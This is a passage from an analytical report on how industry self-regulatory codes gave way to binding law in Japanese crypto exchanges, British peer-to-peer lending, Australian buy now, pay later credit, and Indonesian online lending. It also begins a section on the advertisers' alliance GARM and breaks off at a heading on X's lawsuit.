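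The FSA also acted quickly. The FSA's *Press Releases (2022)* list administrative actions against FTX Japan on 11 November, the day its parent filed for bankruptcy, and on 9 December. The FSA ordered the company to keep its assets in Japan, which it could do because FTX Japan also dealt in derivatives and so came under the securities law. The FSA had no such power over exchanges that dealt only in ordinary crypto until parliament amended the Payment Services Act in June 2025. Before then, an exchange of that kind with a foreign parent in trouble could have sent assets abroad, and the FSA could not have forbidden it.

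The association's contribution looks small by comparison. Its cap on online storage took effect about a year and a half before the cold-wallet law, so it protected customers in the meantime and may have made the legal requirement easier to introduce. By the time FTX failed, the law covered the same ground and applied equally to exchanges outside the association. It is unclear whether the association's audits made FTX Japan any more careful.

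### DMM Bitcoin and the limits of membership

In May 2024 DMM Bitcoin, a registered Japanese exchange, lost about 4,500 bitcoin, then worth around $300 million. American and Japanese investigators blamed North Korean hackers, who had got in through its wallet software supplier. DMM Bitcoin replaced its customers' coins with help from its corporate group, then closed and transferred their accounts to another exchange.

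The Financial System Council's report described attacks like the one on DMM Bitcoin, without naming the company, and concluded that cold wallets alone no longer guarantee safety. Software suppliers did not have to register as exchanges because they did not hold customers' crypto. The association could make its members supervise their suppliers, but it had no authority over the suppliers.

The theft also exposed a gap in compensation. Exchanges had to hold matching tokens only for those in hot wallets, so they did not have to set anything aside for a theft from cold storage. DMM Bitcoin's customers were lucky that the exchange belonged to a wealthy group. A smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt.

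The association's other large weakness is that it covers only part of the market. The FSA receives more than 350 enquiries and complaints about crypto a month, most of them about fraudulent investment offers. Many companies, including some overseas, solicit Japanese customers without registering. Customers can also trade on decentralised exchanges, where software matches buyers and sellers and there may be no company to join an association. Deposits at Japanese exchanges exceeded 5 trillion yen in October 2025, about 1% of the value of all crypto worldwide. Even if the association polices registered exchanges closely, it can have little effect on the worst frauds. The FSA has the same difficulty, though it can issue public warnings and ask app stores to remove unregistered platforms.

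### The 2026 law

By 2025 most Japanese holders were treating crypto as an investment. In one industry survey, 86.6% said they held it mainly because they expected its price to rise over the long term. The government asked the council for advice, and a working group met six times from July 2025. Its members were mostly academics and lawyers, and the association attended only as an observer. The group recommended moving crypto from the Payment Services Act to the securities law, and turning the association's rules "of general applicability" into law. It wanted to leave technical detail in guidelines and association rules, which are quicker to change.

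Its strongest criticism of the existing system was about token information, which only the association's rules had made exchanges publish. The documents were often unclear or did not match what the token's code did. PwC's *暗号資産に係る 2026 年金商法等改正法の成立* (2026), a newsletter from its Japanese law firm, is blunter and treats proper disclosure as something the existing self-regulation could not deliver.

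Insider trading shows most clearly why some rules need a statute. The association had banned it since 2018 but could discipline only its members. The working group cited an American case in which a Coinbase employee told relatives and others which tokens the exchange was about to list, and they made at least $1.1 million. An association could have punished the exchange, and the exchange could have dismissed the employee, but neither could have fined or imprisoned the relatives.

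The cabinet sent a bill to parliament on 10 April 2026, and parliament passed it on 15 July. The bill raised the maximum penalty for trading without registration to ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026). The table compares the association's rules with the binding law, including parliament's earlier changes.

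| Subject | The association's rule | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens exchanges can sell | Members need approval for new tokens | The 2026 law bans tokens that fail official standards |
| Information about tokens | Exchanges publish it | The 2026 law makes issuers and exchanges publish it, with up to ten years in prison for issuers' false statements |
| Insider trading | Banned since 2018 | The 2026 law makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison |
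| Storage of customers' crypto | Cap on online storage since 2018 | Offline storage as a general rule since 2020; the 2026 law adds loss reserves and duties for software suppliers |
| Names of senders and recipients | Late, according to the FSA | A legal duty since June 2023 |

The working group's report had not mentioned the ban on substandard tokens, according to 森 (2026) in *令和 8 年金商法等改正法案 暗号資産制度の改正案*, a commentary for the Daiwa Institute of Research. The FSA plans to set standards for things like how easily people can trade a token and how its transfers are recorded. The association could previously set the threshold for its members, but that threshold will now have to meet a legal minimum.

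The law will probably change exchanges' daily conduct less than the table suggests. Kawai, Aoki and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Fintech 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Tokyo firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, that the rules on exchanges, including the association's, already broadly matched those for securities firms. The larger change is in enforcement. Japan's securities watchdog will be able to investigate insider trading and false statements as crimes, and the authorities will be able to impose financial penalties on people who have never belonged to the association. The law will still bring new costs. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) expects affected businesses to have to review their structures, partly because exchanges will have to build up reserves.

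The crypto provisions are due to take effect within a year of the law's promulgation, so they should apply by the summer of 2027. Existing exchanges can then operate for six months without a new registration, or for up to two years if they apply within those six months. They will have to follow the new rules of conduct throughout, according to PwC. Much of the detail will come in government ordinances, FSA guidelines and rules that the association has yet to write.

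### What remains for the association

The association already has recognition under the securities law, so removing crypto from the Payment Services Act should not end its official status. The working group wanted to expand the association's role. An exchange would review a token first, and the association would then check both the token and the information published about it. The association would also collect trading data from its members to look for manipulation, and put disclosures about all tokens on one website. According to the government's guide to the bill, 金融庁's *金融商品取引法及び資金決済に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案 説明資料* (2026), the government will also be able to appoint self-regulatory bodies, among others, to manage the return of customers' assets when a financial firm fails.

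The Japanese association is best described as a supervised SRO that is maturing, with some displacement of its rules. Displacement fits better than collapse, since the association is clearly still active but binding law is replacing several of its most important rules. The government is also giving the association more to do, whereas British and American industry bodies usually lose their role when the state replaces their codes. The closest parallel is FINRA, whose predecessors also came under closer government control.

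That judgement depends on whether the association can do the work. Some members of the working group thought its capacity needed fundamental strengthening, and others suggested phasing in the new requirements. The association was short of resources in 2021, when it had fewer duties than it will have in 2027. If it cannot hire enough people who are independent of the exchanges, its token reviews and market surveillance will be slow or weak, and the FSA will have a good reason to take them over.

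## Online lending codes replaced by law in Britain and Australia

Japan's crypto exchange association won legal recognition within months of its founding. Online lenders in Britain and Australia wrote their codes without such recognition, and both countries later replaced the codes with law.

A peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platform is a website that matches savers with people or small businesses that want to borrow. The platform takes a fee and generally lends no money of its own, so the savers bear the loss when a borrower doesn't repay.

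Buy now, pay later (BNPL) credit lets shoppers take goods home and pay for them in instalments, usually without interest. The provider pays the shop at once and earns most of its income from fees it charges the shop. Many providers also charge shoppers late fees.

### The British platforms that asked for regulation

Zopa, Funding Circle and RateSetter founded the Peer-to-Peer Finance Association (P2PFA) in August 2011, a year in which British platforms were on course to arrange more than £100 million of loans. The Global Treasurer's *Peer-to-peer Finance Market Launches Self-regulatory Body* (2011) quotes the P2PFA's first chairman, Giles Andrews of Zopa, as saying the association would "police" its standards among members.

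P2P platforms needed a consumer credit licence, but nobody investigated the past conduct of the people who ran them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, did this for people who ran investment firms, but P2P lending was not on the list of activities it supervised.

The P2PFA listed its ten operating principles in a slide presentation. Members had to hold a minimum amount of capital, keep customers' money in a separate, audited bank account, assess whether borrowers could afford their loans, and arrange for someone to keep collecting repayments if the platform closed. The principles did not fix interest rates, so they carried little of the cartel risk that Indonesian online lenders later faced.

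The association later added disclosure rules. Financial Reporter's *P2PFA unveils new transparency standards* describes a requirement that members publish their full loan books and show bad-debt losses in a comparable way. In December 2017 the association told members to stress-test their loans and publish the results, starting in April 2018, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *P2PFA adds stress testing member requirement to operating principles* (2017).

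The association's checks were weaker than its principles. *Senior management systems and controls rules are needed for peer-to-peer lending sector* (2013), from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service Out-Law, points out that each member was supposed to have at least one director whom it would be willing to put forward for FSA vetting, but the member itself decided whether it had one. Out-Law thought that similar vetting by the association would raise confidence but cost a lot. The association did fix one obvious conflict of interest in December 2012, when Christine Farnish, a former consumer director at the FSA, replaced Andrews as chair.

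These platforms were unusual in wanting a law. In late 2012 Zopa and others, including the crowdfunding sites Seedrs and CrowdCube, published an open letter asking British and European policymakers to create a new regulated activity of "operating a direct finance platform", as Out-Law's *Peer-to-peer lenders call for regulatory certainty ahead of 'crowdfunding' summit* reports. The British government had announced that November that it would regulate P2P lending. It did so after representations from the sector, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Crowdfunding* (2014).

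The free-rider problem explains much of this. Any newcomer could open a website and benefit from the trust that the founders were paying to build, whereas a law would make everyone pay. Out-Law added that the platforms saw compulsory rules as a way to win customers, because cautious savers wanted a regulator's approval before they lent.

The platforms wanted relief from rules that fitted their business badly, as well as supervision. In their letter, they complained that existing rules unreasonably limited access to customers. They asked for exemptions from overlapping regimes and for no test of whether an investment suited the customer below a certain amount.

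### The FCA's first rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA, began regulating P2P lending on 1 April 2014. Before then, only platforms that belonged to the P2PFA had specific rules to follow, according to *Peer-to-peer lending firms to face new rules from April* (Smith, 2014). Savers lent £480 million through platforms in 2013, about 150% more than in 2012.

In its policy statement, the FCA (2014) required platforms to describe risks honestly, protect customers' money, hold some capital and plan for their own failure. It chose not to set minimum standards for how carefully platforms checked borrowers, although some respondents to its consultation had warned that this would leave too much to the firms. It said it might be more prescriptive later. The association's code was slightly stricter than the regulator's rules on borrower checks, because it required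 a credit and affordability assessment. The state-backed scheme that compensates bank depositors still did not cover the loans.

The capital requirement was small. A platform had to hold 0.2% of the first £50 million of outstanding loans, 0.15% of the next £200 million, and lower percentages above that, with a fixed minimum of £20,000 that rose to £50,000 in 2017. A platform with £160 million in outstanding loans therefore had to hold £265,000. This capital was meant to keep the business running through a shock and could not have covered substantial loan losses.

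Even this applied only once the FCA had fully authorised a firm. Platforms that already had a consumer credit licence received an "interim permission", which let them keep operating while they prepared a full application, due by the end of March 2016. Farnish's *P2P Lending and Regulation* reports that over 100 companies applied, though many later withdrew. So for several years a platform could truthfully tell savers that the FCA regulated it, even though the FCA had not yet decided whether it was fit to operate.

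### Collateral, Lendy and FundingSecure

Three platforms collapsed between February 2018 and October 2019. Credit Connect's *P2PFA announces new Chair appointment* (2018) lists the P2PFA's eight members as of February 2018, and none of the three platforms is among them.

| Platform | Standing with the FCA | Collapse | Investors' money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | No valid permission; a director faked its register entry | February 2018 | £17.9 million in loans, of which about £11 million is lost |
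| Lendy | Interim permission from 2014, full authorisation in July 2018 | May 2019 | More than £160 million in loans, at least £90 million of it in default |
| FundingSecure | Interim permission from 2014, full authorisation in March 2017 | October 2019 | £80 million in loans from about 3,500 investors |

Collateral was a fraud. The FCA's *Andrew and Peter Currie sentenced to a combined 8 years* (2023) recounts how Peter Currie, a director, had agreed to sell another company, Regal Pawnbrokers, and in December 2015 replaced its details on the FCA's public register with Collateral's. Collateral then spent 18 months advertising itself as authorised. When the FCA ordered it to stop in January 2018, Peter and Andrew Currie took about £750,000 from client accounts. Collateral had applied for full authorisation in March 2016, and the FCA has admitted that it missed chances during that process to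 notice the false entry and acted too slowly once it knew. The FCA paid investors £500 each for the distress.

Lendy, which lent against property, was much larger. It applied for full authorisation on 30 March 2016. The FCA granted it more than two years later, on 11 July 2018, despite having found problems with Lendy's governance and with what the firm told investors about some loans. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive, defended the decision in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, published as the FCA's *Lendy Ltd* (2019). He wrote that refusal might have derailed Lendy's plan to put things right and left nobody able to compensate investors.

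Any regulator that inherits firms already holding the public's money faces that difficulty. But in authorising Lendy, the FCA gave savers an assurance that its own file did not support, and ten months later Lendy was in administration, a form of insolvency. Miller's *What happened to peer-to-peer lending* reports that Lendy owed nearly £152 million to 9,000 investors, and that the administrators claimed the founders had moved £6.8 million offshore for their own benefit. An investigation into complaints about the FCA's handling of Lendy had still not reported in January 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Lendy* (2026).

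FundingSecure began as an online pawnbroker and moved into property development loans, which are much riskier. The FCA's *FundingSecure Limited final decision letter* records that the plan the firm gave the FCA in 2015 described pawnbroking and bridging loans of up to six months. The FCA has apologised for not noticing the change, and for authorising the firm when it had no approved person responsible for client money. It denies that these failings caused investors' losses. Administrators had recovered £53.7 million from borrowers, before costs, by April 2025, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA apologises for failures around FundingSecure authorisation* (2025).

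### Did members behave better than outsiders?

A simple comparison favours the association, since its members avoided the three big failures. Fintech Nexus' *RateSetter is Leaving the P2PFA* (2017) put their share of the UK market at three quarters.

The comparison is weak when counted by firms, though. Suppose 100 platforms were trading, eight were members, and three failed at random. The chance that none of the three was a member is 92/100 × 91/99 × 90/98, or about 78%. With only 50 platforms, it is about 59%. So the eight members would probably have had a clean record even if the code did nothing.

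The association's figures don't settle the question either. Its slides give a default rate below 1.5% for member platforms, but the members supplied that number and there is no matching one for outsiders. Members and outsiders also lent to different people. Zopa made small loans to consumers with good credit records, whereas Lendy and FundingSecure financed property projects. A saver who spread £1,000 across hundreds of Zopa borrowers would have been safer than one who put it into a single building site, whatever code either platform had signed.

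Zopa's history suggests that the careful firms were careful before they joined the association. Zopa opened in 2005, and Farnish, its chair by 2019, reports that its lenders earned positive returns every year, including 2008, three years before the association existed.

The best test of the code came when a large member broke it. RateSetter, one of the three founders, had been lending to other lenders, and the FCA said in February 2017 that it was unhappy with this practice. One of those lenders, Vehicle Trading Group, had lent £12 million to an advertising company called Adpod, which got into difficulty and still owed £8.5 million. RateSetter took over Adpod and promised to absorb any loss, but did not tell its investors until July 2017. It left the association in August, admitting that it had broken the transparency rules. Alternative Credit Investor's *RateSetter withdraws from P2PFA after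 breaching transparency rules* (2017) quotes the association's director as saying that it understood and respected the decision.

RateSetter's customers lost nothing, and its conduct was far less serious than Collateral's. The firm also left the association instead of staying in open breach, which suggests that the rules mattered somewhat to members. But the association announced no penalty, and the only pressure on record before RateSetter's disclosure came from the FCA. The property lender LendInvest left in the same year, and Orca's *The Purpose of the P2PFA* (2017) notes that the two departures brought criticism of the association's purpose and strength.

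Members were probably safer than outsiders, but mainly because safer firms chose to join. There is little evidence that joining made firms more careful, except through the disclosure rules, which gave investors data to check.

### The 2019 rules and the end of the association

The FCA published stricter rules on 4 June 2019, less than two weeks after Lendy's collapse, and they took effect on 9 December 2019. The FCA's *Open consultation* (2019) shows that it had been consulting since July 2018, so the rules were already in progress when Lendy collapsed.

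Retail investors who had not taken financial advice could now put no more than 10% of their portfolio into P2P loans, and platforms had to assess whether they understood the product, according to Morningstar's *FCA cracks down on peer to peer investing*. The rules also required better risk management and clearer disclosure. According to Farnish's summary, the proposals included publishing default rates and comparing actual returns with expected ones, similar to what the association already asked of its members. The law extended that duty to every platform and made breaches punishable by fines.

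A month later the association closed. Its website had been down since the start of January 2020, which officials at first blamed on technical trouble. Alternative Credit Investor's *P2PFA disbands as platforms establish new group* (2020) then reported that members thought the association had done its job. Its last chair, Paul Smee, said that its goal had been to secure outside regulation. Crowdfund Insider's *Shuttered* repeats a description in The Times of the association as "irrelevant". Both accounts can be true, because the association had little left to do once it had the regulation it wanted.

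Five platforms then formed the 36H Group, named after the article of British law that defines P2P lending, inside Innovate Finance, a trade body for financial technology firms. The group worked on policy and promoted the sector. RateSetter, which had left the old association over its breach, was among the first members. Innovate Finance disbanded the group in 2023 and made its firms ordinary members, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Innovate Finance's 36H Group absorbed into trade body* (2023).

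### Australia's buy now, pay later code

Australian buy now, pay later (BNPL) providers were in a more comfortable position than British platforms had been in 2011. Australia's credit law exempted some products with no interest and low fees, so the providers could lend to shoppers without a credit licence. Their trade body, the Australian Finance Industry Association (AFIA), wrote a code that took effect on 1 March 2021. AFIA told New Zealand's business ministry that the code was a comprehensive response to concerns raised by a Senate inquiry, consumer advocates and regulators, including the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

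AFIA said the firms behind the code, among them Afterpay, Zip, Klarna and Humm, had about 95% of the Australian market. The firms most likely to do harm could hardly all have been outside the code, so partial coverage was a minor problem here.

The code also had a better system for checking compliance than the P2PFA. It contained nine commitments to customers. A separate compliance committee could name members that broke them and had to impose sanctions for significant breaches (Hilder and Standen, 2021, *New voluntary BNPL code now in effect*). Michael Schaper, a former deputy chair of the competition regulator, led the committee, which included a consumer representative (AFIA, 2021). Customers would complain first to the provider, then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the national ombudsman for financial disputes. They could also report breaches of the code to the committee.

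The code was weakest on affordability. Members promised to check that the product suited the customer, but the code did not include the responsible lending duties in Australian credit law. Those duties require a lender to ask about income and spending, verify the answers and refuse credit that the customer could not repay without substantial hardship. A provider that approved a struggling customer after a light check might therefore have broken no rule that the committee could enforce.

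AFIA cited the results as proof that the code worked. The BNPL Code Compliance Committee's *Annual Reporting on Activities of the AFIA Code Compliance Committee* (2022) records four complaints in the year to June 2022. AFIA's *BNPL CCC report on self regulation* (2023) says that the code covered 90% of active accounts, that only 0.05 customers per 1,000 went to external dispute resolution, and that providers approved almost 98% of hardship requests.

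A rate of 0.05 per 1,000 is one customer in 20,000, which is very low, but complaints are a poor measure of over-borrowing. A customer who cuts back on food to pay an instalment on time has no dispute with the provider and never appears in the figures. Hardship approvals count only people who knew they could ask for help, and they don't show whether the provider should have lent the money.

ASIC's 2020 research on BNPL users found that some missed payments or went without essentials such as meals to keep up. The Consumers' Federation of Australia (2023) raised concerns, in a submission to a review of the code, about people already in financial hardship who turn to BNPL because they think they have no other choice. It argued that legislation should be their main protection, supported by a robust code, and that the existing code fell short. The submission was advocacy, and the industry's hardship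 figures partly counter it, but its concern reflects the gap in the code better than the complaint counts do.

### What the 2025 law added

Australia's Parliament passed a law in 2024 that brought buy now, pay later (BNPL) lending under the National Consumer Credit Protection Act from 10 June 2025. The law also covers contracts signed before that date, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *ASIC provides important guidance on the BNPL and low cost credit contract* (2025).

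| Subject | The 2021 code | The law since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that signed | Every provider |
| Permission to trade | None | An Australian credit licence |
| Checks before lending | The provider's own assessment that the product suits the customer | Modified responsible lending duties |
| Help for customers in hardship | A promise by members | A duty under credit law |
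| Enforcement | A committee that could name and sanction members | ASIC, with its powers over licence holders |

The licence is probably the biggest change. *ASIC issues guidance to the buy now pay later sector* (Jarvis, Sones and colleagues, 2025) says that providers must hold and keep one, so ASIC can threaten a firm's right to do business. The committee had no comparable power, because a member that objected to a sanction could leave the code and carry on lending.

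ASIC's guide *Low cost credit contracts* (2025) places most BNPL products in a new category, separate from credit cards, with a modified version of the responsible lending duties. The industry therefore got some recognition that its loans were smaller and cheaper than most. Providers must still meet a legal standard before they lend, and the lack of one was the code's main gap.

AFIA is now winding down the code. The *Buy Now Pay Later Code of Practice* lists five remaining firms, Afterpay, Brighte, Payright, Plenti and Zip, and says it will not accept new members. The five are moving to a general AFIA code for finance companies. As in Britain, a statute replaced the industry's rules and a wider trade body took in the members.

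### Preparing for a law or putting it off

China's P2P market shows how little an industry association can do when nobody controls who enters the market. The regulator let the sector develop without specific rules, then introduced limited regulation in 2015 after a series of failures, according to *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation*, a study that draws on interviews in China. When the state sponsored a national association for internet finance in 2016, the country had thousands of platforms and no working licence system. Huang, in *Why did the peer to peer lending market fail in China*, blames the platforms' guarantees that savers would get their money back. Nearly all platforms offered these guarantees, which turned a matching service into an unlicensed bank, and each new competitor gave the others more reason to offer them. The number of platforms fell from about 5,000 at the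 peak to three in November 2020 (Sun, 2020), and none survived the year. Savers lost many billions of dollars.

The failures in Britain and Australia were far milder, and the codes there had a different relationship to the law. An industry code prepares the way for law when the firms behind it ask for legislation and try out rules that a regulator can later apply to everyone, but delays law when they present it as a reason not to legislate. The two kinds of code can be almost identical in wording, so the evidence of which kind a code is comes mostly from what the firms say to government.

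The P2PFA's code prepared the way for statutory regulation. The founders said at the launch that they wanted effective regulation, the government agreed 15 months later, and the FCA took over in April 2014, two years and eight months after the association began. Some of the association's disclosure rules also resembled the FCA's later reforms of 2019. But an industry that asks for a law can influence its content. The platforms asked for a light regime and got one, and the FCA took five years to bring in tighter rules. By then Lendy, a firm it had authorised, had collapsed.

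On balance, the Australian code delayed the law. AFIA presented the code as the industry's answer to the concerns of parliament and regulators, and still called it a leading example of self-regulation in June 2023, months after consumer groups asked for legislation. The law took effect four years and three months after the code. In the Stanford simulations of political contests over regulation, even an undemanding code greatly weakened the case for new rules, which would predict a delay like this.

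No one can know how soon parliament would have acted without the code, and Australian customers were better off with it than with nothing. By 2023 AFIA was saying that the code would evolve alongside government regulation, so it did not resist a law to the end. But for those four years the main protection the code lacked was a legal duty to check that customers could afford to repay, which was also the protection most likely to reduce providers' sales.

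## Industry rules challenged as cartels: Indonesian lenders and the advertisers' alliance GARM

Britain's peer-to-peer lenders and Australia's buy now, pay later firms wrote codes that left each member free to set its own prices. But online lenders in Indonesia adopted a ceiling on what any of them could charge, and in March 2026 the country's competition authority fined 97 of them for price fixing. In the United States, X, formerly Twitter, accused the advertisers' alliance GARM of using shared standards on harmful content to organise a boycott. Courts have since cancelled the Indonesian fines and dismissed X's case. By then the lenders had spent years under investigation, and GARM had shut down.

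### Why competition law distrusts agreements between rivals

A shop that raises its prices risks losing customers to the shop next door. If the two owners agree on a price, that risk disappears and their customers pay more. Competition law therefore forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers, limit output or jointly refuse to deal with another firm (a group boycott). In Indonesia an unwritten understanding is enough to break the law, and firms can be liable for one they reach through a trade association, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2026* (2026), a guide written by practising lawyers.

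An industry code is an agreement between rivals. Most rules in such codes are harmless. Firms that all promise to keep customers' money in separate accounts, for example, still compete on price and quality. The antitrust risk comes when a rule affects what firms charge or whom they trade with, even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that a profession cannot defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

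A safety rule can create a boycott in a similar way. If a group of buyers agrees to purchase only from suppliers that meet a standard, their refusal to buy from others enforces the standard, but it is also a joint refusal to deal. In 1961 the US Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue over such an arrangement, in which gas utilities would not supply gas for burners that lacked their association's seal of approval.

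A maximum price can harm customers, although it appears only to help them. If rivals all know the maximum, they may come to treat it as the normal price. A low maximum can also drive out firms whose customers cost more to serve. The US Supreme Court condemned a maximum-fee agreement among Arizona doctors in 1982.

Governments can authorise agreements that firms could not lawfully make alone, as Congress did for FINRA, the US stockbrokers' body. For rules that rest on the authority of an American state, courts apply the two-part Midcal test, named after a 1980 case about wine prices. The state must have clearly expressed the policy as its own and must actively supervise how firms carry it out. Indonesia exempts conduct that carries out mandatory laws or regulations, but Chambers warns that having a regulator does not by itself protect an industry.

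### The Indonesian lenders' cap

By 2018 Indonesia's licensed online lenders were competing with many illegal ones. An official task force counted more than 3,600 illegal platforms between 2018 and 2021, according to DealStreetAsia. The illegal lenders charged 3% to 4% a day, and some licensed platforms were expensive too. An official of the Indonesian Fintech Lenders Association (AFPI) told VOI, an Indonesian news site, that online loans at the time could cost more than 1% a day, sometimes two or three times that.

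The Financial Services Authority (OJK) wanted borrowers to be able to tell the two groups apart, but its 2016 rules on online lending gave it little legal basis for setting rates itself. AFPI says OJK therefore asked the association to act. In 2018 AFPI capped charges at 0.8% a day in its code of conduct, which more than 150 platforms signed. It halved the cap to 0.4% in October 2021, again, it says, at OJK's request.

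Parliament gave OJK clear power over these charges in a 2023 law, and OJK issued a circular with its own limits that year. AFPI then revoked its code. From 1 January 2025 the limit on consumer loans was 0.3% a day for terms under six months and 0.2% for longer terms, according to a notice from OJK. A second circular in 2025 kept the 0.3% limit for short consumer loans and limited the total of all charges and late-payment penalties, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

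At 0.8% a day, a lender can charge 240,000 rupiah (1,000,000 × 0.008 × 30) on a 30-day loan of 1 million rupiah, about $55 at late-2026 exchange rates.

| Daily charge | Where the rate comes from | Cost of the 30-day loan | Simple yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Low end of what illegal lenders charged | 900,000 rupiah | 1,095% |
| 0.8% | AFPI's maximum from 2018 | 240,000 rupiah | 292% |
| 0.4% | AFPI's maximum from October 2021 | 120,000 rupiah | 146% |
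| 0.3% | OJK's maximum for short consumer loans from January 2025 | 90,000 rupiah | 110% |

AFPI's first cap saved this borrower at least 660,000 rupiah compared with an illegal loan. But the 2018 cap let lenders charge nearly a quarter of the loan for a single month, and the regulator later settled on a limit less than half as high.

### The price-fixing case

The Business Competition Supervisory Commission (KPPU) opened the case on its own initiative in 2023. It announced formal proceedings against 97 lenders in April 2025 and began hearings on 14 August. Investigators alleged that the association's members had agreed on a 0.8% cap, above OJK's benchmark of 0.3% (Kuniawan, 2025, *Indonesia opens cartel case against 97 online lenders over rate cap*). That comparison is unfair to the lenders because the case covered 2019 to October 2023, and the commission itself later found that no OJK regulation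 had clearly required a ceiling in those years.

All nine commissioners heard the case, and on 26 March 2026 they found all 97 lenders guilty. They relied on economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people tend to choose when they have to coordinate without talking because it stands out. For example, two strangers who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place might both go to Grand Central station. The commission considered the 0.8% ceiling a focal point for lenders, because once they all knew it, each could charge close to it and expect the others to do the same.

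The fines totaled 755 billion rupiah, about $44 million, the most KPPU had imposed in a single case. They ranged from 1 billion to 102.3 billion rupiah, and 52 lenders received the minimum, according to Kuniawan (2026), in *97 Indonesian online lenders fined record $44.6m for interest-rate cartel*. The other 45 were fined about 15.6 billion rupiah on average. Some lenders had ignored summonses or withheld data, and the commission counted this against them. AFPI's chairman told Tasyarani (2026) of The Jakarta Post that he feared many lenders would close because they could not pay.

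The commission was right that a voluntary ceiling can raise prices, but it is much less clear that this one did, because that depends on what lenders would have charged without it. If competition would have brought the price of the example loan down to 0.5% a day, or 150,000 rupiah, and the cap led lenders to charge 0.8% instead, the borrower paid 90,000 rupiah too much. But if lenders would otherwise have charged 1.2% a day, the loan would have cost 360,000 rupiah, and the cap saved the borrower 120,000.

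The evidence that the caps raised rates is mixed. The commission accepted that the caps did not bind lenders to a particular rate and that they stayed above market rates. The second point weakens its theory, because if lenders had converged on the cap, it would have become the market rate. The caps may still have pulled rates partway toward them, but showing that would take an estimate of rates without the caps. AFPI said many members charged well below the cap, particularly on business loans, where the risk tends to be lower. One of its former officials complained that cutting the cap to 0.4% had made it harder to lend to riskier borrowers, which suggests that the cap was holding down rates on some loans.

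The think tank Celios criticised the ruling. Its digital economy director, Nailul Huda, said rates had tended to be higher when each firm set its own, and questioned whether KPPU had worked out what the equilibrium rate would have been, according to Investortrust's *97 Perusahaan Pindar Kena Denda Rp 755 Miliar* (2026).

The free-rider problem also makes the focal-point theory harder to accept. Each of the 97 lenders could have won customers by charging slightly less, and nothing in AFPI's code forbade it. A price cartel that cannot punish members for undercutting is as fragile as a safety code that cannot punish members for breaking it. The theory works best if borrowers don't compare prices, which is plausible for people who need cash the same day.

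### An instruction that OJK never wrote down

The lenders' main defence was that they had been following their regulator. They also argued that the cap had not made the industry more profitable and could not apply uniformly to lenders that operate under Islamic law. KPPU applied the American Midcal test and rejected the main defence because no OJK regulation clearly required a ceiling and OJK had not actively supervised it.

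OJK gave its 2018 instruction orally, according to Hutauruk (2026) in *Batas Wewenang OJK dan KPPU Jadi Sorotan dalam Kasus Bunga Pindar*. VOI's *AFPI Ensures That The Determination Of The P2P Lending Interest Rate Boundary* reports AFPI's claim that OJK confirmed the instruction in a letter dated 16 May 2025, about seven years later and less than three weeks after KPPU announced its proceedings. OJK gave the lenders little public support when they lost. In its press release the day after the ruling, OJK (2026) said that it respected the decision and pointed to its own 2023 circular, but did not mention asking for a cap in 2018.

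Most of the lenders appealed to the Commercial Court in Central Jakarta. To appeal in Indonesia, a firm has to provide a bank guarantee of up to 20% of its fine. That is up to 200 million rupiah, or about $11,000, for a lender with the minimum fine, and about 20 billion rupiah for the lender with the largest. At a hearing in August 2026, Adrian Rompis, an administrative law expert at Padjadjaran University, testified that Indonesian law allows officials to give orders orally.

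The court annulled KPPU's decision and every fine on 22 October 2026. One of its reasons was that firms cannot be punished for following directions from the state authority that supervises them, according to Saputra (2026), in *Pengadilan Batalkan Putusan KPPU, Denda Rp 755 Miliar ke 97 Fintech Pinjol*. The judges also said that state agencies should coordinate so that their policies do not contradict one another.

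KPPU has taken the case to the Supreme Court, according to *Pengadilan Niaga Batalkan Putusan KPPU Soal Suku Bunga Pinjol, Begini Respons OJK* (Saputra, 2026). The Supreme Court takes no new evidence and reviews only whether the lower court applied the law correctly. The outcome is hard to predict from recent results. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld five KPPU decisions and rejected four, while the Commercial Court upheld seven and rejected two.

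Whatever the Supreme Court decides, AFPI has lost its role in setting rates. OJK now fixes the maximum in a binding circular, which replaces that part of AFPI's code, although the association remains active. The new ceiling is stricter than the one for which KPPU fined the lenders, but they can follow it safely because the regulator has put it in writing.

### GARM and its categories

Advertisers buy much of their online space through automated systems, so they may not know which videos or posts their ads will appear beside. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body based in Belgium, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to deal with this problem. GARM brought together large advertisers, the agencies that buy space for them, and the platforms that sell it.

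GARM's main product was a shared set of terms for classifying harmful content. Its categories included terrorism, hate speech, adult material, illegal drugs, online piracy and debated social issues. For each category, GARM described a "floor" of content that no advertiser should support and sorted the rest into high, medium and low risk. A games company might allow its ads beside news footage of a war while a toymaker might not, but both could use the same terms to tell a platform what they wanted.

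With common definitions, advertisers don't each have to negotiate their own with every platform, and they can compare platforms more easily. But advertisers also used GARM to bargain with platforms over safety standards, according to Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*. A platform can ignore one advertiser's complaint, but not the same complaint from many of its largest customers. Because large buyers acted together through it, the alliance had more practical influence than most voluntary bodies, but also more legal risk.

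After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many advertisers stopped or reduced their spending there, reportedly because they objected to its approach to hate speech. In July 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report arguing that GARM had probably broken antitrust law by coordinating efforts to withhold advertising from platforms and outlets it disfavoured. The report had no legal force, but it gave potential plaintiffs an account of the alleged boycott to draw on.

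### X's lawsuit

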